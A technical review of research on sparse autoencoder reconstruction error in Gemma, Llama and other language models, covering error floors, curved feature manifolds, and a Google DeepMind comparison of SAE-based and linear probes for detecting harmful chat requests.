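The exact height of the floor for Gemma, estimated at 0.186, is uncertain. A power law with no floor, drawn through the curve's values at 16,384 and 1 million latents, would differ from the curve by only about 0.01 at 131,072 latents. At 16 million latents, however, it would give an FVU of 0.17 instead of 0.20, and at a billion it would give 0.12. The L0 of these SAEs is only approximately constant, and small differences in sparsity could easily matter at this level of precision. The evidence for some kind of flattening is stronger, because the errors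 on GPT-4 and Llama also levelled off.

FVU can also make a dictionary look better than it is if a single direction accounts for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found such directions in the middle layers of ten models. They arise because a few entries take enormous values on certain tokens, and SAEs reconstruct them almost perfectly. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, the unexplained share of everything else is approximately

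FVU / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. In Gemma 2 9B, the dominant direction accounted for 70% of the variance. If an SAE fully explained that direction, an overall fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.06 would mean that 20% of the remaining variance was unexplained.

The curve for layer 20 probably doesn't have this problem to the same degree. Multiplying its FVU of 0.22 at 1 million latents by the same factor would leave 73% of the other variance unexplained, but Delisle and Tan measured only 12 to 33% across their models, even with much narrower dictionaries. The most likely reason is that Engels and colleagues discarded the start of each passage, where such extreme values often occur. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first position in Llama 3.1 8B cut the dominant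 direction's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen it made almost no difference, so a low FVU from another model needs to be checked for a dominant direction before anyone compares it with Gemma's.

### Whether nonlinear error differs in kind

The label "nonlinear" means only that one regression failed to predict this part of the error. Engels and colleagues ran three tests to see whether the nonlinear part also behaves differently from the linear part.

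They first predicted the squared length of each part from the activation, across 329 SAEs. This should work well for a vector that is a sum of nearly perpendicular sparse features. The prediction was almost perfect for the activation itself and clearly worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

The team then trained a new SAE on each part, using the errors of a 16,000-latent dictionary in which the two parts were about equally large. The SAE trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, against 0.54 for the one trained on linear error. Its latents were also harder to describe. When a language model wrote a description of each latent from examples and then used that description to predict where the latent would fire, its accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower for the nonlinear error.

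These differences are in the expected direction, but they are weaker evidence than they may seem. The linear error is a linear transformation of the activation, so if the activation is a sparse sum of directions, the linear error is one too. This gave it an advantage in both tests, and given that advantage, a gap of five percentage points is small. An FVU of 0.59 also means an SAE could explain about two-fifths of the variance in the nonlinear error, so the nonlinear error has some structure.

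In the last test, the team replaced the layer 20 activation with the SAE's reconstruction plus one of the two parts of the error, and measured how much of the model's lost predictive performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear part. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions too.

That doesn't prove that it carries information. Removing it might do damage just by producing an activation unlike those that later layers usually receive. A related dispute concerns SAE error as a whole. As Engels and colleagues recount, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size. Later studies found that this gap disappeared when the comparison used the difference between two real activations instead of a random direction.

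*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a preliminary study on the forum LessWrong, provides some evidence that the error holds information. It examined how Gemma 2 2B chooses between verb forms such as "go" and "goes" after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate". Removing the SAE errors from the residual stream did far more damage than removing them from the attention and feed-forward outputs. Replacing the residual stream errors with those from a matching sentence that called for the other verb form pushed the model towards that form. This would be surprising if the errors only kept activations within a familiar range. But the study didn't separate linear from nonlinear error, so all the information may have been in the linear part.

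### Attempts to reduce the error

Engels and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the nonlinear error. The first kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder, which has to choose the active latents in one simple step and may choose badly. They instead used gradient pursuit, an algorithm that selects latents one after another to fit each activation, and kept the number of latents the same. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. They suspect that the algorithm mostly corrected easy errors, such as latents whose values were too small.

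This result counts against the idea that nonlinear error comes mainly from a weak encoder. Gradient pursuit isn't guaranteed to find the best selection of latents, so some encoder error may remain. But the dictionary's directions, or the small number of latents allowed, now seem more likely causes.

The second attempt used information from earlier in the model. The residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the residual stream at layer 19 and the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network in between. The team used the SAE reconstruction of each of these components to predict the errors at layer 20. Each reconstruction accounted for 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the total error. Layer 20's own SAE reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is misleading because the reconstruction is part of the formula that defines that error. Predictions from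 earlier layers could help researchers trace the source of some of the error, but most of it would remain unexplained.

Engels and colleagues also proposed adding a small dense channel beside the sparse dictionary to carry whatever doesn't suit a sparse description. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues later tested such a channel on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one of the two layers the earlier study focused on. Their channel, which passes information through 24 dimensions, cut the number of latents that fire on a large share of tokens by up to 84%. It also made concepts easier to detect from a few latents at the same sparsity.

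The model relies heavily on the dense part. Removing it raised the loss 7.5-fold, compared with 2.8-fold for removing the 24 directions of greatest variance. It also reduced a topic classifier's accuracy from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 topic-related latents had almost no effect. This supports the view that activations contain something important that a sparse dictionary represents poorly. But the channel isolates that component without breaking it into readable parts, so the score may improve while less of the activation is explained. A linear channel can also directly reduce only the linear error. It could reduce the nonlinear error only indirectly, by making the rest of the activation easier to fit.

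Restricting the training data to one subject had a similar effect. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby of the company Parsed trained SAEs on layer 20 of the same two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. They report that these SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size. The linear error fell, and a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear.

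We would expect this from the three-way split if much of the linear error consists of missing features, because a dictionary that doesn't have to cover poetry and computer code has more latents for diseases. O'Neill and colleagues also conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain requires, but the remaining nonlinear error is a reason to doubt that. A collection of specialist dictionaries would not by itself explain the whole model, since someone would still have to establish how their latents relate to one another.

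Delisle and Tan reduced error differently, by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. In Qwen, where that direction held nearly all the variance, this cut the error on everything else by 33.9%. In the other models they tested, the improvement was 0.8 to 4.9%.

### What a predictable error is worth

On an optimistic reading, an error this regular should be correctable. An autoencoder can learn missing features if it has more latents or a narrower domain, and a dense channel can carry some of the rest. If the linear error could all be removed, FVU at 1 million latents would fall from 0.22 to 0.12, well below the supposed floor of 0.186.

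But predicting an error is much easier than explaining it. An SAE that always returned zero would have an error equal to the activation, which a linear map could predict perfectly without helping anyone understand the model. This also suggests why the error vector is less predictable in wider dictionaries, which have already captured more of what a linear map could recover. Shi and colleagues similarly caution that the linear prediction identifies structure in the error, not interpretable features. The 0.12 would count as progress only if researchers could also interpret the map that produced it.

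The pessimistic interpretation is that part of the activation will never fit a sparse list of directions. That part could be noise. Shi and colleagues describe a control in which Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on pure noise. Doubling the width reduced the error by only about 3%, compared with about 16% on activations from GPT-2 small, so a noisy component would look much like a floor on the error. The unexplained part could also be curved or multidimensional features, which would be a more serious omission. The experiments on Gemma don't distinguish between these possibilities, and errors that the SAE itself introduces could produce the same pattern.

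These results do support a narrower pessimism about making the same SAEs wider at the same sparsity. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a 64-fold increase in width left the nonlinear error about the same, and a stronger encoder didn't reduce it much either. The error did fall when more latents were active, but that made the description more complicated. Even this narrower conclusion may not hold generally, because at four other layers, two in each of the Gemma 2 models, the nonlinear error decreased somewhat as the SAEs got wider, although there were too few SAEs at those layers to be sure of the trend.

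## Gemma 2 layer by layer: why larger dictionaries may stop helping

An SAE treats every feature as a single direction, scaled by how strongly the feature is present. It therefore needs several latents to approximate a feature that traces a curve or fills a surface. This may be one reason part of the error on Gemma 2 hardly shrank as the dictionaries widened. Several teams have found curved features in language models, but it is still uncertain how much of the error these features cause.

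### Days of the week on a circle

Concepts that repeat in a cycle are the clearest examples. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed mainly in which day of the week they named. Along the directions of greatest variance, the days formed a ring. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday also changed the model's predictions gradually, so the ring seems to affect what the model does. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. Researchers call these curved structures feature manifolds.

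A circle is one-dimensional because a single number, the angle, fixes a position on it, but it spans two dimensions of activation space. Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 and a dictionary has latents in evenly spaced directions. If only one latent may fire, the reconstruction is exact only for points that lie in a latent's direction. Doubling the number of latents halves the largest angle between a point and its nearest latent, which cuts FVU to roughly a quarter. If two latents may fire, a dictionary of four is enough for perfect reconstruction, because every point is a weighted sum of two neighbouring directions.

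| Latents on the circle | FVU, one active | FVU, up to two active | Average sum of values, up to two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 0 | 1.01 |

The last column is the quantity that the ordinary sparsity penalty multiplies by λ. It keeps falling after the reconstruction is perfect, for the same reason that a single merged latent gave a lower penalty for the activation (3, 4). Adding latents therefore lowers the training loss, even though four can already reproduce the circle.

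The extra latents make the description longer without making it clearer. A dictionary could have an easily described latent for each day of the week, but the list wouldn't show that the days form a cycle. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a similar ring of months in layer 8 of the open model Mistral-7B. In an existing SAE, they identified 77 latents that responded to the names of the months. The 12 that contributed most to representing the months accounted for only 28% of the activity in that set.

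They also prove how quickly the cost can grow. Suppose that a feature occupies d dimensions, that it varies freely within them, and that only k latents may fire on it. If k is smaller than d, the number of latents needed to keep the largest error below ε grows at least as fast as

(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

For a feature in six dimensions, halving the error multiplies this bound by 32 if only one latent can fire, by 4 if two can fire, and by 2 if three can fire. Once six can fire, six directions at right angles reproduce the feature exactly, although an SAE needs a few more directions because its latents can't take negative values. So the bound grows quickly when a feature has many dimensions and too few latents can fire to represent it. An L0 of 50 is more than enough for one such feature, but all the features present on a token share those 50 latents.

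Having enough active latents doesn't guarantee that training will find the compact solution. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish *capture*, in which the same small group of latents represents the whole manifold, from *tiling*, in which each latent covers one region. On artificial data made from known manifolds, capture was best when about four latents were active. Unrelated manifolds shared latents when fewer were active, and many redundant latents fired at every point when more were. In real language models, they found a mixture of capture and tiling, with continuous concepts split across many latents.

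### Where extra latents would go

Tiling matters for coverage because a latent on a common circle is not available for a rare concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, larger dictionaries learned concepts roughly in order of frequency. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when tiling would disrupt that pattern. Their model treats training as the division of N latents among features so as to minimise

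Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

Here pᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the remaining loss when the feature is present. The model assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation, though neither assumption is quite true of real SAEs.

A straight feature that is either on or off needs only one latent, which reduces its loss from 1 to λ. More latents don't reduce it further. If every feature is of this kind, N latents are best used to cover the N most common features. The loss on a manifold, however, can keep falling as latents are added. Suppose that a circle is present on one token in ten, and that another latent would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.0001. The average gain per token is 0.00001. A first latent for a straight feature that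 occurs once in a million tokens might reduce the loss on that token by 0.9, for an average gain of 0.0000009. Adding a latent to the circle therefore lowers the training loss about 11 times as much, even though it adds no new concept.

Two exponents determine which kind of gain is larger as dictionaries grow. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to n^−β. This α describes the data and is not the width exponent in OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4.

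- If α is less than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to width.
- If β is less than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the number of features found per latent tends towards zero.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for instance, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this problem. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, and β was well below α. A dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

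Nobody knows the values that determine whether real dictionaries behave like this. To estimate α, the team ranked the latents of a few Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fired. Frequency scaled with rank to a power between −0.57 and −0.74, and they infer from this that α is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the power in their formula is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative, which the model doesn't allow. Zipf's law, which seemed to fit the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, corresponds to an α of 0, and any positive β would then avoid the problem.

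The experiments on β gave opposite results for two kinds of artificial manifold. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss fell slowly and steadily. β was about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions, and SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents on the higher-dimensional spheres. When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. Those SAEs had learned the compact solution, with one latent for each end of each axis.

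The encoder may explain the difference. A latent fires when the activation extends far enough in its direction. With a threshold of 0.9, it fires within 26 degrees of its direction on a circle of radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5. The same latent therefore covers a wider range of directions when activations are stronger. The proof by Dalili and Mahdavi that extra latents always lower the penalised loss assumes ideal latent values, which a simple encoder may not be able to produce. The proof also doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

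Features in real models vary in strength, which Michaud and colleagues consider probably the strongest argument against the bad case. They also looked for tiling directly in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Latents crowded onto one circle should point in nearly the same direction, but the team found few that did. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one dictionary they examined more closely, all those neighbours were dead. Heavy tiling of circles is therefore unlikely in that layer. This is weaker evidence against tiling of manifolds with more dimensions, because thousands of latents can spread over a sphere in eight dimensions without any two being that closely aligned. They conclude that the question remains open.

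### Geometry across 68 layers

If curved or high-dimensional structure limits SAEs, the layers with more of it should benefit less from wider dictionaries. *The Geometric Wall* tests this prediction on all 844 SAEs that Google released for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have 68 layers in total. At most layers, Google had trained SAEs of only two widths, about 16,000 latents and either 65,000 or 128,000.

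The analysis has two stages. In the first, the team fitted the scaling law without a floor to each layer separately:

log L = a + b log n + c log k + g log n log k

L is the error, n is the dictionary width and k is the L0. The width exponent, −(b + g log k), determines how fast the error falls as the dictionary widens. The team compared this exponent across layers at k = 50. In the second stage, they tried to predict it from the shape of each layer's cloud of activations, measured on different text.

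Two of the team's four measures matter most: intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways activations vary locally, which the team estimated from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours. To measure curvature, they fitted one flat patch to an activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, then calculated how much more of the variance fell outside the larger patch.

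Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in the width exponent between layers of the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Layers with greater curvature had smaller exponents. But geometry changes steadily with depth, so curvature might predict the exponent only because it tracks a layer's position in the model. To test this, the team repeatedly hid a block of adjacent layers, about a quarter of the total, left out one more layer on each side, and predicted the hidden exponents from the rest. In the table, an R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative value is worse.

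| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, hidden layers | 9B, all layers | 9B, hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, straight line | 0.47 | −1.05 | 0.40 | −1.81 |
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, flexible spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

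Geometry predicts the exponents of held-out layers clearly better than depth does. The comparison somewhat favors geometry, though, because polynomials and splines extrapolate badly, while the geometric measures come from the held-out layers themselves. Any property that rises and falls with the exponent would have the same advantage. When the team first removed the smooth effect of depth, geometry could not predict the remaining variation. Depth also failed to predict the variation that geometry did not explain. Better evidence for geometry is that curvature measured on one model predicted the exponents of the other, with an R² of 0.92 from 2B to 9B and 0.97 in the other direction, although both models belong to the same family.

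The curvature measure may also register scattered noise as curvature. Thirty points can span at most thirty directions, so a flat patch with around twenty dimensions captures most of their variance almost automatically, while 200 points leave more of their variance outside the patch. Straight features that are present on some neighbours and absent on others could also register as curvature.

The exponent mixes two effects, because a floor on the error makes progress look slower even when the error above the floor shrinks at the same rate. At three layers of the 2B model with more dictionary widths, the exponent fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature increased, but it stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 when the fit included a floor. This suggests that curvature raises the floor and hardly affects how fast the error above it shrinks.

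### 150 artificial manifolds

To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, the team built 150 manifolds in a space of 128 dimensions. Each began as a flat patch of 4 to 16 dimensions. They left 13 patches flat and added waves to the others to bend each by a chosen amount. They then trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents at five widths, from 256 to 4,096.

Dimension by itself explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, compared with 9% for curvature. But curvature explained more of the variation in the error at the largest width, 51% compared with 23% for dimension. The SAEs reconstructed the flat patches with less than 0.002% error.

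These figures leave out manifolds of six dimensions or fewer because 32 active latents can cover all the directions in which such manifolds extend and bend at any point. A curved surface of d dimensions has d directions along it at each point and can bend into as many as d(d + 1)/2 others. For a circle, the total is 1 + 1 = 2, the number of active latents that made reconstruction exact. For six dimensions, the total is at most 6 + 21 = 27, but for seven it can reach 35. The layers of Gemma for which the team could fit a floor have an estimated 15 to 26 dimensions. Even 15 dimensions could require 135 active latents, far more than the 50 in the comparison.

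Adding latents can keep reducing the error caused by curvature, but the number needed rises steeply with dimension. *The Geometric Wall* argues in an appendix that with so few active latents, some error would remain even in an infinitely wide dictionary. But in that argument the error is proportional to the squared distance over which a flat approximation has to hold, and this distance shrinks as the latents get closer together. On the circle with one active latent, FVU falls towards zero as the number of latents grows. In its conclusion, the paper is more careful and claims only that extra width reduces this error slowly over the widths people can train.

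The experiment shows that either property can limit an SAE when everything else is equal. But each artificial dataset contained a single manifold, so the SAE didn't have to divide its latents among different features. Each Gemma activation probably combines many features, so the experiment doesn't show how much the two properties limit SAEs there.

### From a fitted floor to a real one

Estimating a floor requires dictionaries of at least three widths, which Google had trained at only three layers of each model. Within each model, the layers with higher dimension and curvature had higher fitted floors. Three layers can be ranked in six ways, so if every ranking were equally likely, the floors would follow this order in both models 1 time in 36. This result is suggestive, and *The Geometric Wall* doesn't claim more than that.

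The way Google trained these dictionaries may exaggerate the flattening. It trained those with up to 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens and those with 1 million on 16 billion. The widest would have needed about 60 billion to be equally well trained, according to a rule that Gao and colleagues derived for GPT-4. Too little training raises the wide dictionaries' error, which makes the curve level off too soon. The same doubt applies to the floor of 0.186 that Engels and colleagues fitted to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, because they used the same dictionaries.

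Studies of other scaling laws also give reason for caution. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and fitted laws to independent samples of 128 runs each. The laws agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible error, the equivalent of a floor, varied widely. The team consider such estimates unreliable until the curve has begun to level off. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, simulated curves whose true floor was zero and fitted the usual formula to them. The fitted floor accounted for anywhere from 1% to 98% of the error, depending on the shape of the curve.

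An SAE curve that would mislead in this way is easy to build. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations contain a range of components, some with more structure than others. Suppose there are just two, and neither has an error floor. They contribute 0.10 and 0.20 to the total error at 16,384 latents, and each eightfold increase in width removes about 65% of the first component's error and about 10% of the second's. A power law with a floor still passes exactly through the first three points of the total error curve.

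| Width | True FVU | Fitted law with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 131,072 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| 1 million | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 8 million | 0.151 | 0.155 |
| 4 billion | 0.107 | 0.139 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.137 |

At 8 million latents, the two curves still differ by less than 0.005. Beyond about 40 million, the true error drops below the supposed floor. *The Geometric Wall* compared the law with a floor against other formulas, including a sum of two power laws, and the law with a floor scored better on a standard criterion at five of the six layers. However, that criterion penalises extra parameters, and over a 64-fold range of widths a very slow power law is almost indistinguishable from a constant.

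Even so, the error curve already flattens within the measured range, which supports the prediction that another tenfold increase in width will bring only a small gain. For anyone deciding whether to train a larger dictionary, that matters more than whether the error at unlimited width is above zero.

### Dictionaries for curved features

If straight directions are the problem, a different kind of dictionary might do better. Dalili and Mahdavi replace each latent with a group of several directions and limit how many groups, rather than how many directions, can fire. They also penalize groups for using more dimensions than they need. One group can then represent an entire circle, which reduces the incentive to split it up during training.

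On Mistral-7B, the months became much easier to find. Of the eight groups that responded to month names, two accounted for 67% of the activity, and in the dominant group the twelve months' averages formed a complete ring in calendar order. Part of this improvement is automatic, because each group contains several directions and fewer groups are needed. On GPT-2, the researchers compared the two designs with matched budgets. The grouped dictionary showed less absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on examples where a more specific one does. It also predicted the members of a family of concepts more accurately from a few numbers, but its reconstructions were worse.

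So this design has made features easier to read without lowering the error. As dictionaries get wider, its error might still level off below that of an ordinary SAE, even if it starts higher. To test this, researchers would have to train grouped dictionaries at several widths and compare them with SAEs that have the same number of active directions. Matching only the number of active groups would favour the new design, because one active group can supply several numbers.

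Bhalla and colleagues instead keep the ordinary SAE and look for groups of latents afterwards. They fit an Ising model, borrowed from physics, which gives each pair of latents a number for how strongly they tend to fire together or exclude each other. Exclusion matters because latents that cover different parts of a circle rarely fire on the same token. On artificial data, the resulting groups matched the true manifolds even when no compact set of latents had captured them. On a language model, the method found manifolds the team already knew from labelled examples, as well as new ones.

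This suggests that ordinary dictionaries contain more of the geometry than their individual latents reveal. But Bhalla and colleagues call the method unreliable, because some latents respond to a mixture of things, and they recommend it only until better dictionaries exist. The method also can't reduce the reconstruction error, because it doesn't change the dictionary.

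## Google DeepMind's test against linear probes and its change of priorities

Reconstruction error matters in practice only if people need the missing part of an activation. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They used SAEs to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B and compared the results with linear probes. The linear probes did better, and in the same post the team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. The team had good reason to hope for a different result, because it had built Gemma Scope.

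### Why a few latents might generalise better

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against one. Smith and colleagues instead wanted a task that they could describe without mentioning interpretability. It had to have an objective score, matter to other people and give SAEs a plausible advantage. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, then SAEs should already make something possible that was hard without them.

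The Google DeepMind team chose the task of detecting whether a user is asking a chat model for something harmful. The label depends only on the request, so a harmful request still counts as harmful even if the user has tricked the model into complying.

The team expected a linear probe to do at least as well as an SAE on data like the training data, because only the probe learns from labels. They hoped SAEs would do better on out-of-distribution data, where a probe can fail by relying on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in data like the training data but not elsewhere. Testing the probe on examples held out from the original dataset doesn't reveal this mistake, because the pattern works there too.

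An ordinary linear probe can easily fit such patterns. On Gemma 2 9B it has 3,584 weights, enough to fit almost any labelling of 4,000 points unless the points are arranged in a special way. A sparse probe can use only a few SAE latents. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, and that the SAE had a latent or a small cluster of latents for each. A sparse probe would then find those latents and have little capacity left to fit accidental patterns.

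### The harmful-intent experiment

The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test. The training and validation examples came from the same sources. They included harmful requests that the team had disguised and harmless requests that contained harmful-looking text, so the wording alone was a poor indicator of whether a request was harmful. The out-of-distribution examples came from other collections and included kinds of disguise absent from the training data.

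The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The team tried taking each entry's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and using only the activation at the marker that closes the user's turn. The highest values generally worked best, but the single activation was nearly as good. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model gathers information about harm at that marker.

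They scored each probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89.

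The linear probe was almost perfect on all three sets. The table also shows how much performance fell when a linear probe used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation.

| | Training | Validation | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation, AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss with the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss with the fine-tuned SAE's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

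Probes based on a single latent were much worse and couldn't fit the training data, although the best one from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the linear probe in some out-of-distribution tests. The team also tried between 2 and 50 latents. Five closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data. These larger sparse probes were nearly perfect on the validation set but clearly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted. How the team chose the latents made little difference.

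The losses in the last two rows can't come from using too few latents, because a probe on the reconstruction can use every active latent. If the losses are in AUROC, like the first row, the original SAE's reconstruction lowered the out-of-distribution score from 0.999 to about 0.951. The probe would then misrank about one pair in 20 instead of one in 1,000. The loss on the validation set was about 27 times smaller. The reconstruction therefore kept nearly everything the probe needed for familiar prompts but lost some of what it needed for unfamiliar ones. At least part of the variance that these SAEs leave unexplained matters for a practical task.

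The linear probe's near-perfect score also limited what the experiment could show, because with only 0.001 left to gain, a sparse probe could match it but not beat it by a meaningful margin. The team would have counted a slightly lower score as a success if the SAE had worked in a noticeably different way. Even so, a task on which linear probes made many mistakes would have been a better test of the claim that sparse probes generalise better.

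AUROC also measures only how well a probe ranks prompts. Monitoring a chat model requires choosing a score above which the probe raises an alarm, and a cut-off that works on familiar prompts may be too high or too low for new ones. Smith and colleagues nonetheless think linear probes are already good enough for many kinds of monitoring that needs little compute.

### Training the SAEs on conversations

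The team worried that its first comparison had been unfair to SAEs. Google had trained the original chat SAEs on the chat model's activations, but the text was ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts. The training data included none of the model's own answers, so the SAEs might have lacked latents specific to conversation.

Smith and colleagues therefore trained some SAEs from scratch on conversations and fine-tuned existing ones on the same kind of data. Both methods helped, and neither was consistently better. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe, but it reduced the out-of-distribution loss from reconstruction by only about a fifth.

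Further changes made no clear difference. The team reset some of the latents before fine-tuning, in case all of them already represented other concepts. They also added the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data, which should have helped if the SAEs had been trained on too few prompts of this kind. However, the team warns that its setup may have been too noisy to detect small improvements.

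### A question-mark latent

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless examples, from the Alpaca dataset, included questions, while the harmful ones, from HarmBench, were all instructions. A probe could therefore have given any question a lower harm score without learning anything about harm. The team found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the main experiment.

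This complicates the comparison, because the linear probe's near-perfect score comes from data that the team had cleaned with the help of an SAE. On the original data, the probe would presumably have learned some of these patterns and generalised less well. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read the data themselves.

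But researchers may not need an SAE to find flaws like this in their data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar flaws with simpler methods, such as running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the passages it scores highest. An SAE is still convenient because the flaw is in the data, so researchers can look for it with an SAE for Gemma 2 even if they plan to train their probe on a different model.

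### Whether the SAE or the task was at fault

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations for the poor results and guess that more than one is correct. The most damaging for these particular SAEs is that their dictionaries lack some of the directions that indicate harmful intent, so a sparse probe has to approximate them with whatever latents are available. The loss from reconstruction supports this explanation, since the SAE dropped information that a linear probe could use in the original activation.

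The SAEs may also have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form. Suppose that each kind of harmful request has its own direction, made up of 0.6 of a shared "harmful" direction and 0.8 of a direction specific to that kind. A linear probe along the shared direction gives 0.6 for every kind, including kinds missing from its training data. An SAE could represent each request with one shared latent and one specific latent, but training for sparsity favours a single merged latent, as it did for the activation (3, 4) in the three-latent dictionary. The merged latents for two kinds overlap by only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so with a threshold of 0.5, a latent for one kind wouldn't fire on the other. A sparse probe built from the familiar kinds would then miss a new one. Nobody has shown that Gemma represents harm this way, but the example shows how a sparse probe could fit its training data and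 still generalise badly.

Both would be faults of the SAE, though better training might fix them. The SAE would not be at fault if harmful intent were not a simple combination of concepts. The labels may depend on hundreds of small considerations and on the values of the people who wrote the rules. Even a perfect SAE would then give a poor sparse probe, because 20 latents couldn't cover all the considerations. Smith and colleagues find it surprising, on this view, that the linear probe generalised so well. But a linear probe can add up hundreds of concepts along one direction, so it could succeed even if harmful intent weren't simple. This explanation is mainly a criticism of the choice of task, unless one thinks a good dictionary must isolate the concepts people most want to detect.

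Another possibility is that the SAEs represent spurious patterns just as cleanly as real signs of harm. The question-mark latent may have been perfectly accurate. In that case, the dictionary is sound, and the mistake was to expect a probe limited to a few latents to pick the right ones. A person could fix this by reading the latents and excluding those that look irrelevant. The team had in effect already done this by cleaning the data, which also helped the linear probe.

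Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a broader objection when he discussed the results online with members of the team. He thinks sparse probes might not generalise much better even if an SAE broke activations into understandable latents with nothing missing. In his view, the experiment tested a more general claim about interpretability, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thinks a fairer test of SAEs would let people choose which latents a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those latents.

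A reader in the same discussion pointed out that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's. An SAE that had learned the model's concept would then score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark, even though the SAE described the model more accurately. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

These objections greatly weaken the sparse-probe evidence against SAEs, but they do less to explain why the SAEs' reconstructions lost information that the linear probe used. A complete dictionary would have preserved that information, whether or not it amounted to a simple concept. This loss is the clearest sign of a fault in the SAEs themselves, though the evidence comes from a single layer of one model.

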